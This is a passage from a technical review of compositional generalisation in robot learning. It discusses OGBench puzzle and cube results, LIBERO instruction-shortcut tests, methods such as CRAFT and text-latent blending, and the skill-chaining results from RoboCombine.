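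| | 10 million | 18 | 14 | 16 | 2 | 57 |
| | 100 million | 13 | 14 | 21 | 4 | 64 |
| | 1 billion | 12 | 16 | 36 | 4 | 71 |
| Eight cubes | 1 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 10 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| | 100 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 36 |
| | 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 21 |

The puzzles are strong evidence for the long-horizon explanation. SAC+BC and its n-step version use the same network and recordings and differ only in the length of the return and a separately tuned cloning weight. On the 4 × 5 puzzle with a billion transitions, the n-step version raises success from 16% to 71%. SHARSA reaches 95% on this puzzle with only 10 million transitions, while IQL reaches only 19% with a billion, so the recordings evidently contain enough to solve it.

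The eight-cube results fit this account much less well. Longer returns alone leave the score at 0%. Hierarchical flow BC reaches 27% without a value function, so it can't owe its success to more accurate values. SHARSA does no better than hierarchical flow BC with a billion transitions, and most of its score comes from one goal, which it solves 99% of the time. SHARSA's success falls from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with a billion. Limited training may be one reason, since five million updates on batches of 1,024 go through a billion transitions only about five times.

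Subgoals also change which combinations the agent has to handle. A low-level policy trained on states and subgoals 50 decisions apart learns only from pairs that occur in the same recording. Given a new final goal, it can still work with familiar pairs if the high-level policy proposes a sensible subgoal. Part of the gain from hierarchy could therefore come from making an unseen composition look more like a seen one. Park and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical policy generalises better and has a simpler function to learn.

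### What a billion transitions still leave out

*Dual Advantage Fields* (Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of offline goal-conditioned learning as finding the best behaviour even for states and goals that never occur together in training. By that standard, Park and colleagues' controls remove much less novelty than the size of the data suggests.

The 4 × 5 puzzle has about a million patterns, so there are about 1.1 trillion pairs of a start and a goal. At roughly 30 presses per recording, fewer than one in 2,000 of those pairs occur within the same recording in a billion transitions. On the 4 × 6 puzzle, the share is one or two in a million. Nearly every test of an arbitrary start and goal is therefore still an unseen composition.

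By the same estimate, the dataset of 10 million transitions contains at most three in ten of the 4 × 5 patterns and about four in a million of the pairs. SHARSA, trained on this dataset, still succeeded in 95% of attempts overall and at least 83% on each of the five goals. Unless the test goals are unusually well represented in the data, the agent must have recombined what it had learned. IQL and SAC+BC failed with the same data, so a shortage of combinations alone can't explain their scores.

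Cube arrangements are harder to count because cube positions vary continuously. Suppose each cube could be in ten places that matter for control. Four cubes would then have about 10,000 arrangements and eight would have about 100 million. Ten million recorded moves could cover at most a tenth of the eight-cube arrangements, or at most one in 2,500 if each cube had 20 places. The check with two cubes showed that the scripts produce useful data, but it can't show that the recordings cover eight-cube arrangements. Doubling the number of cubes also roughly doubles the horizon, so either missing combinations or the longer horizon could account for the failure.

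A cleaner test would keep the horizon fixed and change only the coverage. One could delete every recording that passes through certain arrangements, train on the rest, and compare success on goals that involve those arrangements with success on goals that don't. Park and colleagues didn't run this test, but their scripts make it feasible.

### Where these tasks stand in late 2026

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* has the strongest results on the billion-transition puzzles, using a method called DCRL. DCRL treats a value as γ raised to the number of steps to the goal, so the value of a route is the product of the values of its two halves. It splits a stretch of recording at its midpoint, then splits the halves, and so on down to single steps. It learns values for the shortest pieces first, then for longer ones. For a goal 800 decisions away, with 25-step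 returns at the lowest level, this takes a chain of 5 estimates, compared with 31 in ordinary n-step learning. A separate n-step objective joins pieces of different recordings.

The order of learning matters a great deal. In the humanoid maze, DCRL succeeded 93% of the time, but only 18% when it learned the longest pieces first. In combination-lock, its value errors stayed nearly flat as the lock grew to 2,048 states, while ordinary 64-step learning accumulated errors quickly, so longer returns delay error accumulation but don't prevent it.

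Several other 2026 papers use OGBench's large puzzles and cubes, but many of their scores come from a different test. Chung and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues use the single-task version, in which researchers train a separate policy for each goal, using a reward specific to that goal. The table lists the versions separately.

| Method | Version | Transitions | 4 × 5 puzzle | 4 × 6 puzzle | Four cubes | Eight cubes |
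|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARSA, Park and colleagues' final scores | Any goal | 1 billion | 96 | 71 | not tested | 21 |
| SHARSA, as scored in the DCRL paper | Any goal | 1 billion; 100 million for four cubes | 90 | 55 | 74 | 15 |
| DCRL | Any goal | 1 billion; 100 million for four cubes | 100 | 87 | 37 | 5 |
| Universal horizon model | One goal per policy | 10 million | 16 | 11 | 16 | not tested |

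Only the first three rows are comparable, and even there the training differs. For IQL, SAC+BC and contrastive RL, most of the scores in the DCRL paper match Park and colleagues' scores after one million updates, not their final scores after five million. DCRL leads on both puzzles with either set of scores. The universal horizon model's 16% on the 4 × 5 puzzle comes from a different learning problem and a hundredth of the data, so it isn't evidence that the puzzle has become harder. Zheng and colleagues' method, VAST, also trained one policy per goal, and scored 20% on that puzzle and 1% on four cubes.

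DCRL's results on cubes are the best evidence yet that a long chain of value estimates isn't the main difficulty there. With four cubes, it scored 37%, about the same as IQL's 41% and half of SHARSA's 74%. The paper concludes that horizon length can't be the only thing making the cube tasks hard, because their horizons are shorter than those of the humanoid maze, where DCRL does best. Why hierarchical methods do better on cubes remains unexplained.

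The same split between cubes and puzzles appears in other experiments. In the single-task version of OGBench, Zheng and colleagues added five-step returns to flow Q-learning. Success rose from 15% to 27% on the 4 × 4 puzzle but fell from 30% to 4% with two cubes. Each method's settings could explain some of this, but a general fix for long horizons should not lower success so much on a task with only two objects to move.

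### Rereading the original puzzle and cube scores

In OGBench's 2024 results, goal-conditioned IQL scored 14% on the 4 × 5 puzzle with 3 million transitions and 12% on the 4 × 6 puzzle with 5 million. These scores now look like weak evidence about composition. They mostly reflect how IQL learns values, since IQL does little better with hundreds of times more data, while methods with shorter horizons solve most of the goals from 10 million transitions.

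Dataset size still matters below some threshold. With one million transitions, SHARSA and n-step SAC+BC both scored 0% on the 4 × 5 puzzle, and ordinary SAC+BC scored 17%. These scores may be too low because Park and colleagues tuned every method on the billion-transition data. But the original datasets are larger than the size at which SHARSA fails and smaller than the size at which it nearly always succeeds, so too little data could have limited a better method too.

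Thin coverage remains the best explanation for IQL's drop between the 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 puzzles, because Park and colleagues found that the standard methods improve on the 4 × 4 puzzle with more data.

With four cubes, more data seems to help a great deal. Goal-conditioned IQL scored 0% when trained on OGBench's original 5 million transitions and 41% with 100 million in the DCRL paper's comparison. The two experiments may also differ in network size and in how they describe the goal to the agent. But if most of the rise comes from the data, the original 0% score was partly due to missing arrangements. Park and colleagues also removed the swap from the two-cube test after finding that it required substantial generalisation beyond the recordings, which is further evidence that missing arrangements contribute to failure.

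### Images, small datasets and real robots

Park and colleagues chose an idealised setting to study decision-making by itself. A robot with a camera would also have to locate the cubes, and errors in locating them could cause failures that no change in horizon would fix. They also used recordings in which nearly every short stretch shows competent behaviour.

Chung and colleagues tested a method that averages n-step returns of several lengths along recorded trajectories. On OGBench's scene tasks, it scored 76% on the ordinary recordings and 6% on noisier ones. A one-step method that learns its policy the same way fell only from 40% to 27%. Human demonstrations contain pauses, fumbles and retries, so n-step returns might be less useful on them than on clean scripted movements.

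A real laboratory would also have far fewer recordings. At ten decisions a second, one robot would need just over three years running continuously to record a billion transitions. The DCRL paper includes a smaller test in CALVIN, a simulated manipulation environment where the agent must complete four subtasks in a row. The training data consists of 1,239 recordings covering 34 subtasks. DCRL completed all four subtasks in 8% of attempts when it received exact positions, compared with 3% for the best hierarchical method. When it received images, DCRL succeeded in 1% of attempts. Shortening the chain of estimates helps here too, but more than 90% of attempts still fail.

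## LIBERO: recombining familiar scenes and instructions

Agents in CompoSuite and most OGBench experiments receive exact positions. A LIBERO agent receives camera images and a written instruction, and has to work out which visible objects the instruction refers to. Its policy can therefore fail in a way the earlier suites could hardly show, by acting on the scene and making little use of the instruction.

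### Tests that repeat the training tasks

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark from 2023 designed to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks. Developers now report VLA scores on it more often than on any other benchmark. Its four main suites have ten tasks each.

| Suite | What stays the same | What changes between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One scene | The goal, such as putting the wine bottle on the rack or turning on the stove |
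| Object | The goal, a basket | The grocery item to fetch, and the arrangement of other items around it |
| Spatial | The object and goal, a black bowl and a plate | Where the bowl starts |
| Long | Little | Mostly two-step tasks, such as turning on the stove and putting a moka pot on it |

In the standard test, a developer fine-tunes a VLA on demonstrations of these tasks and then runs it on the same tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task by its instruction, objects, surroundings, starting positions and success condition. Only the starting positions differ between training and testing, and the difference is barely visible. Every combination in the test is therefore in the training data, so the test has no unseen tasks for calculating a generalisation gap. A policy that had memorised one movement per task could score close to 100%.

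Zhou and colleagues tested three VLAs: OpenVLA, which is open-source, and π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. They changed one aspect of the tasks at a time and ran 50 attempts per task. The table gives average success rates in per cent over the four suites.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| Object's colour, texture or size | 93 | 91 | 96 |
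| Wording of the instruction | 97 | 91 | 96 |
| Surroundings | 68 | 39 | 53 |
| Positions of objects | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| The task itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the closest to an unseen composition, because the new task requires a different object or action that appears elsewhere in the training data. The drop in the row above it has more to do with which states the recordings cover. π0.5's 21% in that row averages very uneven results. In the Goal suite, it solved four tasks at least 88% of the time after the objects moved and never solved the other six.

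Zhou and colleagues attribute the standard scores to memorised movements. When they replaced an instruction to fetch the salad dressing with "xxx", the policy still fetched the salad dressing. If they are right, a policy that copes with rewording may not be using the instruction at all. However, this example comes from the Object suite, and the suites differ a great deal in how much a policy needs the instruction.

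### When the image identifies the task

Suppose a training set has two scenes. In scene A, a milk carton stands in the middle of the table with a ketchup bottle off to one side, and every demonstration fetches the milk. In scene B, the two are swapped, and every demonstration fetches the ketchup. A policy that uses only the image can reach near-zero training error, because the layout determines the recorded actions, so nothing in the training pushes it to use the instruction. If it is shown scene A and asked for the ketchup, it will pick up the milk.

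If half the demonstrations in scene A fetch the milk and the other half fetch the ketchup, the image no longer determines the action, so the policy can reduce its training error by using the instruction. H(ℓ | v) measures the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains once the image v is known. It is zero when the image determines the instruction and one bit in this example. At the start of an episode in LIBERO's Goal suite, where one scene has ten tasks, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

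The uncertainty shrinks as the episode goes on. In the Goal demonstrations, the robot picks up the cream cheese in only one task, which ends with the cheese in the bowl. Once the gripper holds the cheese, the image again determines the action, and the rest of the instruction is redundant. A policy could therefore need the instruction to choose an object but gain little from using it to choose where to put that object. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a standard VLA was overconfident in predicting the nouns of Goal instructions from images alone. If those images included later stages of the task, some of that confidence was justified.

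### Blank and swapped instructions

A blank instruction shows how much of a policy's success depends on the image alone. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instruction from three VLAs that score 85% or more on every suite with it. One of them was OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning recipe. These are the success rates in per cent without an instruction:

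| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83 | 98 | 10 | 85 |
| π0 | 28 | 27 | 3 | 16 |
| π0.5 | 68 | 57 | 10 | 72 |

OpenVLA-OFT's score doesn't drop on the Object suite, where the layout identifies the task, but it loses nearly all of its score on Goal, where the layout doesn't identify the task. A policy that always performed the same one of the ten Goal tasks would score 10%. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) instead reports a large drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite. The Goal result from Fang and colleagues is more credible because a second group also found it.

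The second group, Xie and Alanwar (2026), also ran a more informative test in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* They kept the starting state fixed, swapped in the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene, and checked which task the policy completed. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 97% of episodes. On Object, it completed the instructed task in at most 1% and the scene's original task in at least 97%. A single policy trained on all four suites completed the instructed task in 98% of episodes on Goal and 0% on Object. With gibberish or a blank instruction on Goal, the policy defaulted to one task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it.

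These results are strong evidence for the shortcut, because the same policy follows instructions in one kind of scene but not the other, and where it fails, it competently performs the old task. The Goal result is not evidence of composition, though, because the demonstrations include every swapped task in that same scene.

π0.5 behaved differently on Object. It completed the instructed task in 28% of swapped episodes, the old one in 30% and neither in 42%. The training recipe therefore affects how strongly the image dominates. π0 is less dependent on the image still. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a phrase such as "do something", and π0 succeeded in 43% of Object attempts and 2% of Goal attempts.

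Xie and Alanwar also tried to create a shortcut. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal suite with a coloured square in the corner of every training image, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The square identified the task perfectly, so the simple account predicts that the policy would learn to rely on it. But when the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy still completed the instructed task 92% of the time, against 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy trained with squares performed the task that the square indicated in only 7% to 8% of episodes.

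They suggest that OpenVLA's pretraining had already given it a way to use the words, which reduced the training error before the square could affect what it learned. So a predictive image produces a shortcut only if the network can use it more easily than the instruction. That may be true of the arrangement of a whole table but not of a small square.

### Choosing an object and handling it

When a robot fails on a new instruction, it may have chosen the wrong object or mishandled the right one. Fang and colleagues distinguish these failures in LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that pairs familiar LIBERO layouts with new but feasible instructions. They score separately whether the gripper touches the instructed object and whether the robot finishes the task. Across the benchmark, π0.5 touched the right object in 31% of attempts and finished the instructed task in 13%, but completed the scene's original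 task in 61%. Some of the 50 tasks use objects absent from fine-tuning, so these averages reflect new objects as well as unseen compositions.

In one group of 15 tasks, the instruction asks for an object that was only part of the background in training. Fang and colleagues ran these tasks again after removing the object that the original task used. The instruction and the target stayed the same, but average success across the three VLAs rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had evidently been drawing the robot away from the target.

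With it removed, π0 touched the right object in 93% of attempts but succeeded in only 51%, so more than 40% of its attempts failed after the correct choice. The fine-tuning data contains no demonstrations of grasping background objects, so missing motor skill probably accounts for many of these failures.

*MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that policies also choose the wrong object in a different simulator, RoboTwin 2.0. Each training task behind its object-selection scenes has one fixed goal, so a policy never needs the instruction to choose between objects. The researchers ran policies several times from the same starting state, naming a different object each time. Ten policies followed every instruction on only 3.9% of 1,000 starting states, while choosing without regard to the instruction would give 16%. An agent built on GPT-6 reached 88%, so the instructions were clear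 enough to follow. The problem also appeared on unmodified training tasks, and missing manipulation skills didn't explain it. Instruction following partly recovered when an agent chose the object and the policy only had to move it.

### New pairs of object and target

The blank and swapped tests show whether a policy uses the instruction, but a policy can use it and still fail on an unseen composition. Yang and colleagues first tested four published VLAs, already fine-tuned on LIBERO, on the Goal scene. Six of its ten tasks pair an object with a target, such as the bowl with the stove. These tasks cover three objects and five targets, so nine of the 15 possible pairs have no demonstration. From those nine, the team chose five that looked physically feasible and reused the wording of the original instructions.

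The table gives success rates on the demonstrated and new pairs, then the share of attempts on new pairs in which the robot completed a demonstrated task instead. All figures are percentages.

| Policy | Demonstrated pairs | New pairs | Old task with the right object | Old task with the right target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 95 | 3 | 10 | 49 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 51 | 38 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 89 | 20 | 42 | 4 |
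| GR00T N1.7 | 96 | 2 | 39 | 26 |

π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs actions as discrete symbols, and GR00T N1.7 is a VLA from Nvidia. π0.5's typical mistake fits the account of a shortcut that appears partway through a task. Told to put the wine bottle on the stove, it picked up the bottle and put it on the rack, one of the two places where the demonstrations put a bottle.

π0 made the opposite mistake. In about half its attempts, it moved the wrong object to the right target, such as putting the bowl on the stove when the instruction asked for the cream cheese. The Goal scene looks much the same at the start of every task, so π0 must have got the target from the instruction. It seems to have matched one phrase to a whole demonstrated task. Both mistakes replace a new pair with a familiar one, but only π0.5's is easily explained by the image.

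π0.5's 51% also shows that the near-zero scores in LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks don't hold for every recombination. Results vary widely even between pairs. π0-FAST put the cream cheese on the plate in 88% of attempts and the wine bottle on the plate in none.

Yang and colleagues then built two benchmarks in the LIBERO simulator, in which the scene always contains the same objects. The first has four cubes and four plates in matching colours, and the robot must put one cube on one plate. They recorded 50 demonstrations for each of the four same-colour pairs and tested the other 12. This diagonal design covers 100% of single elements and 25% of pairs. The second benchmark uses two colours and adds a button to press at the end, which gives eight combinations of cube, plate and button. The demonstrations cover the all-red and all-blue combinations. In each of the other six, only one of the three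 pairs of elements appears in the demonstrations.

The design makes a shortcut very easy to learn, because the colour of the cube in the gripper always predicts the plate. It also leaves out most pairs, so a low score by itself could reflect either the shortcut or limited coverage. The table gives the percentage success on unseen combinations, first for the two-step benchmark and then for the three-step one.

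| Training method | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all weights | 8 / 1 | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Fine-tune the pretrained part with LoRA | 46 / 15 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| Freeze the pretrained part | 21 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Counterfactual action guidance | 67 / 22 | 7 / 1 | 5 / 2 |
| Train each skill separately | 26 / 6 | 13 / 0 | 13 / 2 |
| CRAFT | 84 / 63 | 64 / 41 | 72 / 32 |

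Fine-tuning all the weights gave at least 98% success on the demonstrated combinations in every case, so the policies could pick up each cube and reach each plate. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, helped π0.5 considerably but not the others.

Counterfactual action guidance is a remedy from Fang and colleagues. It runs the VLA alongside a policy that sees only images, and executes

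a = a_image + ω(a_full − a_image),

where a_full is the action chosen with the instruction and a_image is the one chosen without it. An ω above 1 exaggerates whatever difference the instruction makes. If the instruction makes no difference, the two actions are equal and there is nothing to exaggerate. That may be why the method helped π0.5 with LoRA, which already solved nearly half of the new pairs, and did little for the other two models.

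Training each skill separately also did badly. The policy learned from segments with labels such as "place on the green plate", and a simple rule switched it to the next skill when the gripper closed. Every segment for the green plate shows a green cube in the gripper, so splitting the demonstrations doesn't remove the link between cube and plate.

### Aligning skills across demonstrations

CRAFT, the method Yang and colleagues propose, trains the policy on instructions for the missing combinations without recording those combinations. Take an image in which the robot is carrying the yellow cube, and change the instruction so that the cube should go on the green plate. No recording gives the right action for this pair of image and instruction. There are recordings of the robot putting a green cube on the green plate, but their actions start from a different position, so copying them directly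 would be wrong. CRAFT handles this in four steps:

1. A vision-language model finds the frame in each demonstration where the robot stops picking and starts placing. Every frame then has a skill label, such as "place on green plate".
2. The VLA summarises its input as two sets of numbers. The skill representation comes from the image and the instruction, and the state representation comes from the image alone. The part of the network that produces actions receives only these two.
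3. Training swaps skill representations between demonstrations. A representation from another demonstration of the same skill should still predict the recorded action well, and one from a different skill should predict it badly.
4. For the changed instruction, CRAFT takes the skill representation from the yellow-cube image with the words "green plate". It combines this with the state representation from a real recording of the green cube on its way to the green plate, and trains the network to predict the action in that recording.

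In the fourth step, the state representation encodes the arm's position, and the recorded action is correct for that state. The error falls only if the skill representation encodes "go to the green plate". The cube in its image is yellow, so that goal has to come from the instruction. The action-producing part of the network is frozen during this step, so it can't adapt to a bad skill representation.

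Step 3 uses a contrastive loss. If e₊ is the prediction error with a representation from the same skill and the eⱼ are the errors with three other skills, the loss is

−log[exp(−e₊/τ) / (exp(−e₊/τ) + Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ/τ))],

with τ = 0.1. If the errors are 0.1 for the same skill and 0.4 for each of the others, the loss is about 0.14. If all four are 0.1, it rises to 1.39, because the representation then makes no difference to the action.

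CRAFT also uses a second kind of changed instruction, which should not affect the robot's next action. For example, changing the plate in the instruction from yellow to green should make no difference while the robot is still reaching for the yellow cube, so the network must still predict the original action.

In the ablations, the method needed both instructions that keep the current skill and instructions that change it. With the new architecture and no extra losses, π0.5 solved 2% of unseen pairs. Adding the contrastive loss gave 0%. Adding only instructions that keep the current skill also gave 0%, adding only instructions that change it gave 15%, and adding both gave 84%. GR00T N1.7 followed the same pattern, with 12% for the better kind alone and 72% for both.

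One possible reason is that either kind alone creates a new shortcut. The policy can learn to switch skills whenever the combination is unfamiliar if every unfamiliar instruction requires a switch, or to continue with the current skill if none does. Only a mixture of the two forces it to identify which part of the instruction currently matters.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the skill representations carry over. Replacing a representation with another from the same skill changed π0.5's predicted actions by 4% on average, while replacing it with one from a different skill changed them much more. They also varied the instruction while keeping the image fixed. With CRAFT, the predicted movements separated according to the cube or plate named, but after ordinary fine-tuning they largely overlapped.

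The improvement carried over to a real robot arm with four cubes, four plates and 20 demonstrations of each same-colour pair. On these demonstrated pairs, π0.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and π0.5 with CRAFT each succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. On the 12 new pairs, ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 9 of 60 attempts and CRAFT in 43. In one example, the ordinary policy picked up the blue cube as instructed but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one.

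The simulated scores are probably somewhat high, because Yang and colleagues tested six saved versions of each policy on the unseen combinations and reported the highest success rate. They did this for every method, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute scores, and choosing the best version can't explain a rise from 8% to 84%. They trained each policy only once, so the small variation they report covers only differences between test attempts.

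The results still weaken the thin-coverage explanation for these benchmarks. CRAFT learns from the same recorded actions as ordinary fine-tuning, so the recordings contained enough to solve most of the new pairs. CRAFT adds coverage of the instructions. It requires a fixed order of operations and at least one demonstration of every skill, so it can't handle new orders of skills, which RoboCombine and RoboHiMan test.

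### Blending the text representations of two tasks

CRAFT changes the policy's weights, whereas Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, changed π0's internal state while it ran and kept its weights fixed.

π0 converts each word of an instruction into a list of numbers and updates the lists in every layer of the network. Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations of a task, recorded these lists and averaged them. The result is the task's text latent, T. To check what it contains, Li gave π0 a blank instruction and added T to the lists at every step. Success rose from 28% to 94% on the Object suite, from 16% to 82% on Goal and from 23% to 81% on Spatial. The text latent therefore holds most of what π0 needs to identify a task.

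Li then blended the latents of two tasks to perform a third. For "put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet", T₁ comes from putting the cream cheese in the bowl and T₂ from putting the bowl on top of the cabinet. At step i, the method adds

(1 − α)T₁ + αT₂ − [(1 − α)T₂ + αT₁] = (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

to the lists, where α = i/λ rises from 0 to 1 and λ is roughly the length of an average episode. At the start, this adds T₁ and subtracts T₂. Halfway through it adds nothing, and by the end it adds T₂ and subtracts T₁. The robot starts out as if it were fetching the cheese for the bowl and finishes as if it were taking the bowl to the cabinet.

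Li tested this on 20 new tasks, called libero-ood. Each task combines a grasp location and a release location that both appear in the training demonstrations, but never in the same task. π0 succeeded in 9% of attempts without blending and 83% with it. Three other VLAs, also without blending, succeeded in between 1% and 21%.

Li also tried a much simpler change, giving π0 the ordinary instruction for the first task and switching to the second task's instruction halfway through. π0 succeeded in 69% of attempts, so it could carry an object to a place where it was never taken in the demonstrations. For these short tasks, the unfamiliar handoff state between grasping and placing was not the main obstacle.

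The same switch gave 35% with π0-FAST, 2% with UniVLA and 0% with OpenVLA-OFT, so the result doesn't apply to VLAs in general. It also differs from Yang and colleagues' result, in which a π0 trained on separate skills and switched between them solved only 13% of new pairs. The number of training tasks may explain the difference, since Li's π0 was trained on many LIBERO tasks and Yang's on four pairs in which each cube always went with the same plate.

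Li chose the two source tasks for each new task and set when the blended policy moved between them, using a much shorter λ for one task in which the objects were close together. π0 could perform the parts when given that schedule, but couldn't work it out from the new instruction.

### Training on blended attempts

Peng, Lu and Peng (2026), in *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models*, turned Li's technique into a source of training data. Their method, ACT-VLA, works in three stages:

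1. A VLA attempts the new tasks in the simulator with blended text latents.
2. A filter keeps only the attempts that complete the task within a step limit. It retains about 30 to 40 per task and labels each with an instruction made from parts of the two original ones.
3. Ordinary BC then trains a policy with the added recordings, in roughly the same number as the originals.

The finished policy needs neither blending nor a schedule. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on the new tasks that recombine the Spatial and Goal suites.

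| Policy | New Spatial tasks | New Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, original data | 36 | 47 |
| π0.5, with added recordings | 88 | 96 |
| π0, blending while it runs | 81 | 85 |
| π0, with added recordings | 86 | 91 |

For π0 with the original data alone, Peng and colleagues list 2% on the new Spatial tasks and 16% on the new Goal tasks. Li reported 16% on Spatial and 2% on Goal, so the two numbers are probably swapped in one of the tables, but the improvement is large either way.

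However, the added recordings are of the test tasks, so the trained policy isn't recombining anything at test time, and the final test has the same flaw as the standard LIBERO test. The recombination happened earlier, when the blended policy produced its successful attempts. The simulator also had to judge attempts on the test tasks, a limitation shared by the self-improvement loop in CompoSuite.

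As with that loop, a cleaner test would leave half of the new combinations out of the blending and score the policy on those, to show whether it can learn from examples how to recombine in general. The experiments on choosing demonstrations address whether some combinations are more useful for this than others.

It is also unclear how much the extra training lowers success on the original tasks. The reported π0.5 scores on the four standard suites are identical to the decimal before and after this training, which suggests that the earlier scores were copied and the model was not retested. For π0, the added recordings lowered success by one to three points.

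### What the policy already knows

The success of blending shows that π0 has learned the movements for most of these tasks, but Li's other experiments suggest that it ties them to places more than to objects. In one test, Li put a carton of orange juice where the wine bottle normally stands and moved the bottle to another spot within reach. Given the text and latent of the wine-bottle task, π0 went to the bottle's old spot and picked up the juice.

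The same thing happens in the Object suite without any blending. Five of its ten target objects are always in the centre and the other five are always at the top right. Li gave the instruction "pick up the cream cheese" in all the centre tasks and "pick up the alphabet soup" in the rest. Four VLAs fetched the original target in 86% to 99% of attempts, even though the cream cheese and soup were elsewhere on the table. These policies largely use an object's name as a label for a location. When Li moved the targets to any other place, all four scored 0%, much as OpenVLA and π0 did when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects.

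The 83% is therefore a narrower result, because the libero-ood tasks put the object to be grasped and its destination where the demonstrations had them, so π0 had to join two familiar movements. A robot that has to find the cream cheese in a new kitchen needs a skill that depends on the cheese rather than on its location, and blending can't create that skill if the robot's policy didn't learn it in training.

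The cube tasks from Yang and colleagues are a slightly harder test, because each cube starts at a different point near the plate of its own colour and the policy has to locate it. But the plates never move in the simulated scenes, so a CRAFT policy could treat "green plate" as a fixed location. Moving the plates between attempts would show whether the policy had learned more than a location.

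## RoboCombine and RoboHiMan: chaining known skills in new orders

The LIBERO tests recombine a grasp and a release within one short task. A working robot also has to go straight from one task to another, such as putting a cup on a coaster and then putting bread in a basket. Fifty skills form 2,450 ordered pairs of different skills, so developers would like to record each skill separately and leave the chaining to the policy. CALVIN, a simulated benchmark from 2022, tested chains by giving a policy one instruction after another and ending the chain at the first failure. *AtomicVLA* (2026) points out that a robot that recovers and finishes late therefore gets no credit. Zhang and colleagues used RoboCombine to try to find out which part of the chaining process fails.

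### Training on complete sequences

The first experiment tested the obvious alternative of recording some of the sequences. A VLA trained on atomic skills was trained further on a mixture of single-skill recordings and a limited number of complete sequences, then given each two-part instruction as a whole. It succeeded in 40.0% of attempts on sequences from its training set, 15.0% on new sequences that partly overlapped with them, and 4.4% on sequences classed as disjoint from them.

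Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy memorised sequence templates. The generalisation gap of 25 to 36 points fits that conclusion, though the policy scored only 40% on familiar sequences, so it had not learned those well either. The result does not show whether a policy that has learned only single skills could chain them if it received one instruction at a time.

### Replacing one part at a time

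The diagnostic method, Hierarchical Subtask Execution, splits the job into three parts. A language model turns the command into an ordered list of known skills. A small network, the progress predictor, takes the front camera image and the current instruction and estimates how much of the skill is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system moves to the next skill. The VLA receives only the instruction for the current skill. Because it outputs actions in chunks, a new instruction takes effect when the next chunk begins.

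Zhang and colleagues then compare versions of the system that differ in one part:

1. In the basic version, the language model chooses the order and the progress predictor chooses when to switch.
2. In the "ordered" version, the benchmark supplies the correct order.
3. In the "oracle" version, the benchmark also supplies the correct moment to switch.
4. In the "enhanced" version, the order and timing stay correct and a better-trained VLA replaces the original.

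If success rises sharply between two neighbouring versions, the part that changed was causing failures. The table gives ordered success (both steps done, in order) for four policies, over 380 attempts each. Its first column is the average success rate on the 50 skills individually, from earlier tests in the same simulator. All figures are percentages.

| Policy | Single skills | Whole instruction at once | Correct order | Correct order and timing |
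|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motus | 88.7 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| FastWAM | 91.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| LingBot-VLA | 86.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| π0.5 | 82.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Correct timing raised Motus's score by only 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. Even when given the order and timing, the best policy failed four times out of five, so most of the failures come from carrying out the skills. Being good at single skills isn't enough either, since FastWAM scored highest on them but got less than a third of Motus's score on the sequences.

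The isolated scores give a rough idea of how far the models fall short when chaining skills. For 18 of the 19 sequences, both skills have a clear match among the 50 training tasks. If the two skills in each sequence succeeded independently at their isolated rates, Motus would complete about 77% of these sequences and π0.5 about 64%.

The policy performs one skill at a time, and the second skill takes about as many decisions as it does alone but starts from a different state. The long-horizon explanation therefore doesn't account for this shortfall. Motus, for example, turned a switch in 84% of isolated attempts. It succeeded in 35% of attempts at the sequence that puts bread in a basket and then turns the switch, and in 0% at the three sequences that turn the switch after placing a container, a fan or a phone.

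### The start-state gap

Recordings of an atomic skill usually begin from a standard state, with the arms in their usual position and the objects untouched. In a sequence, the second skill has to begin from the state the first one left, for instance with the gripper beside the cup it has just released. Zhang and colleagues call this mismatch the start-state gap. *AtomBridge* (2026) defines it more formally as a mismatch between the distribution of states in which the policy ends one skill and the distribution of the next skill's ready states. Ready states are the states in a skill's demonstrations before the robot begins to handle the target. Where the two distributions barely overlap, the next skill starts outside the policy's training data.

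Transition conversion measures how well a policy crosses this gap. It is the share of attempts completing the first step that also complete the second. Ordered success is therefore first-step success multiplied by transition conversion.

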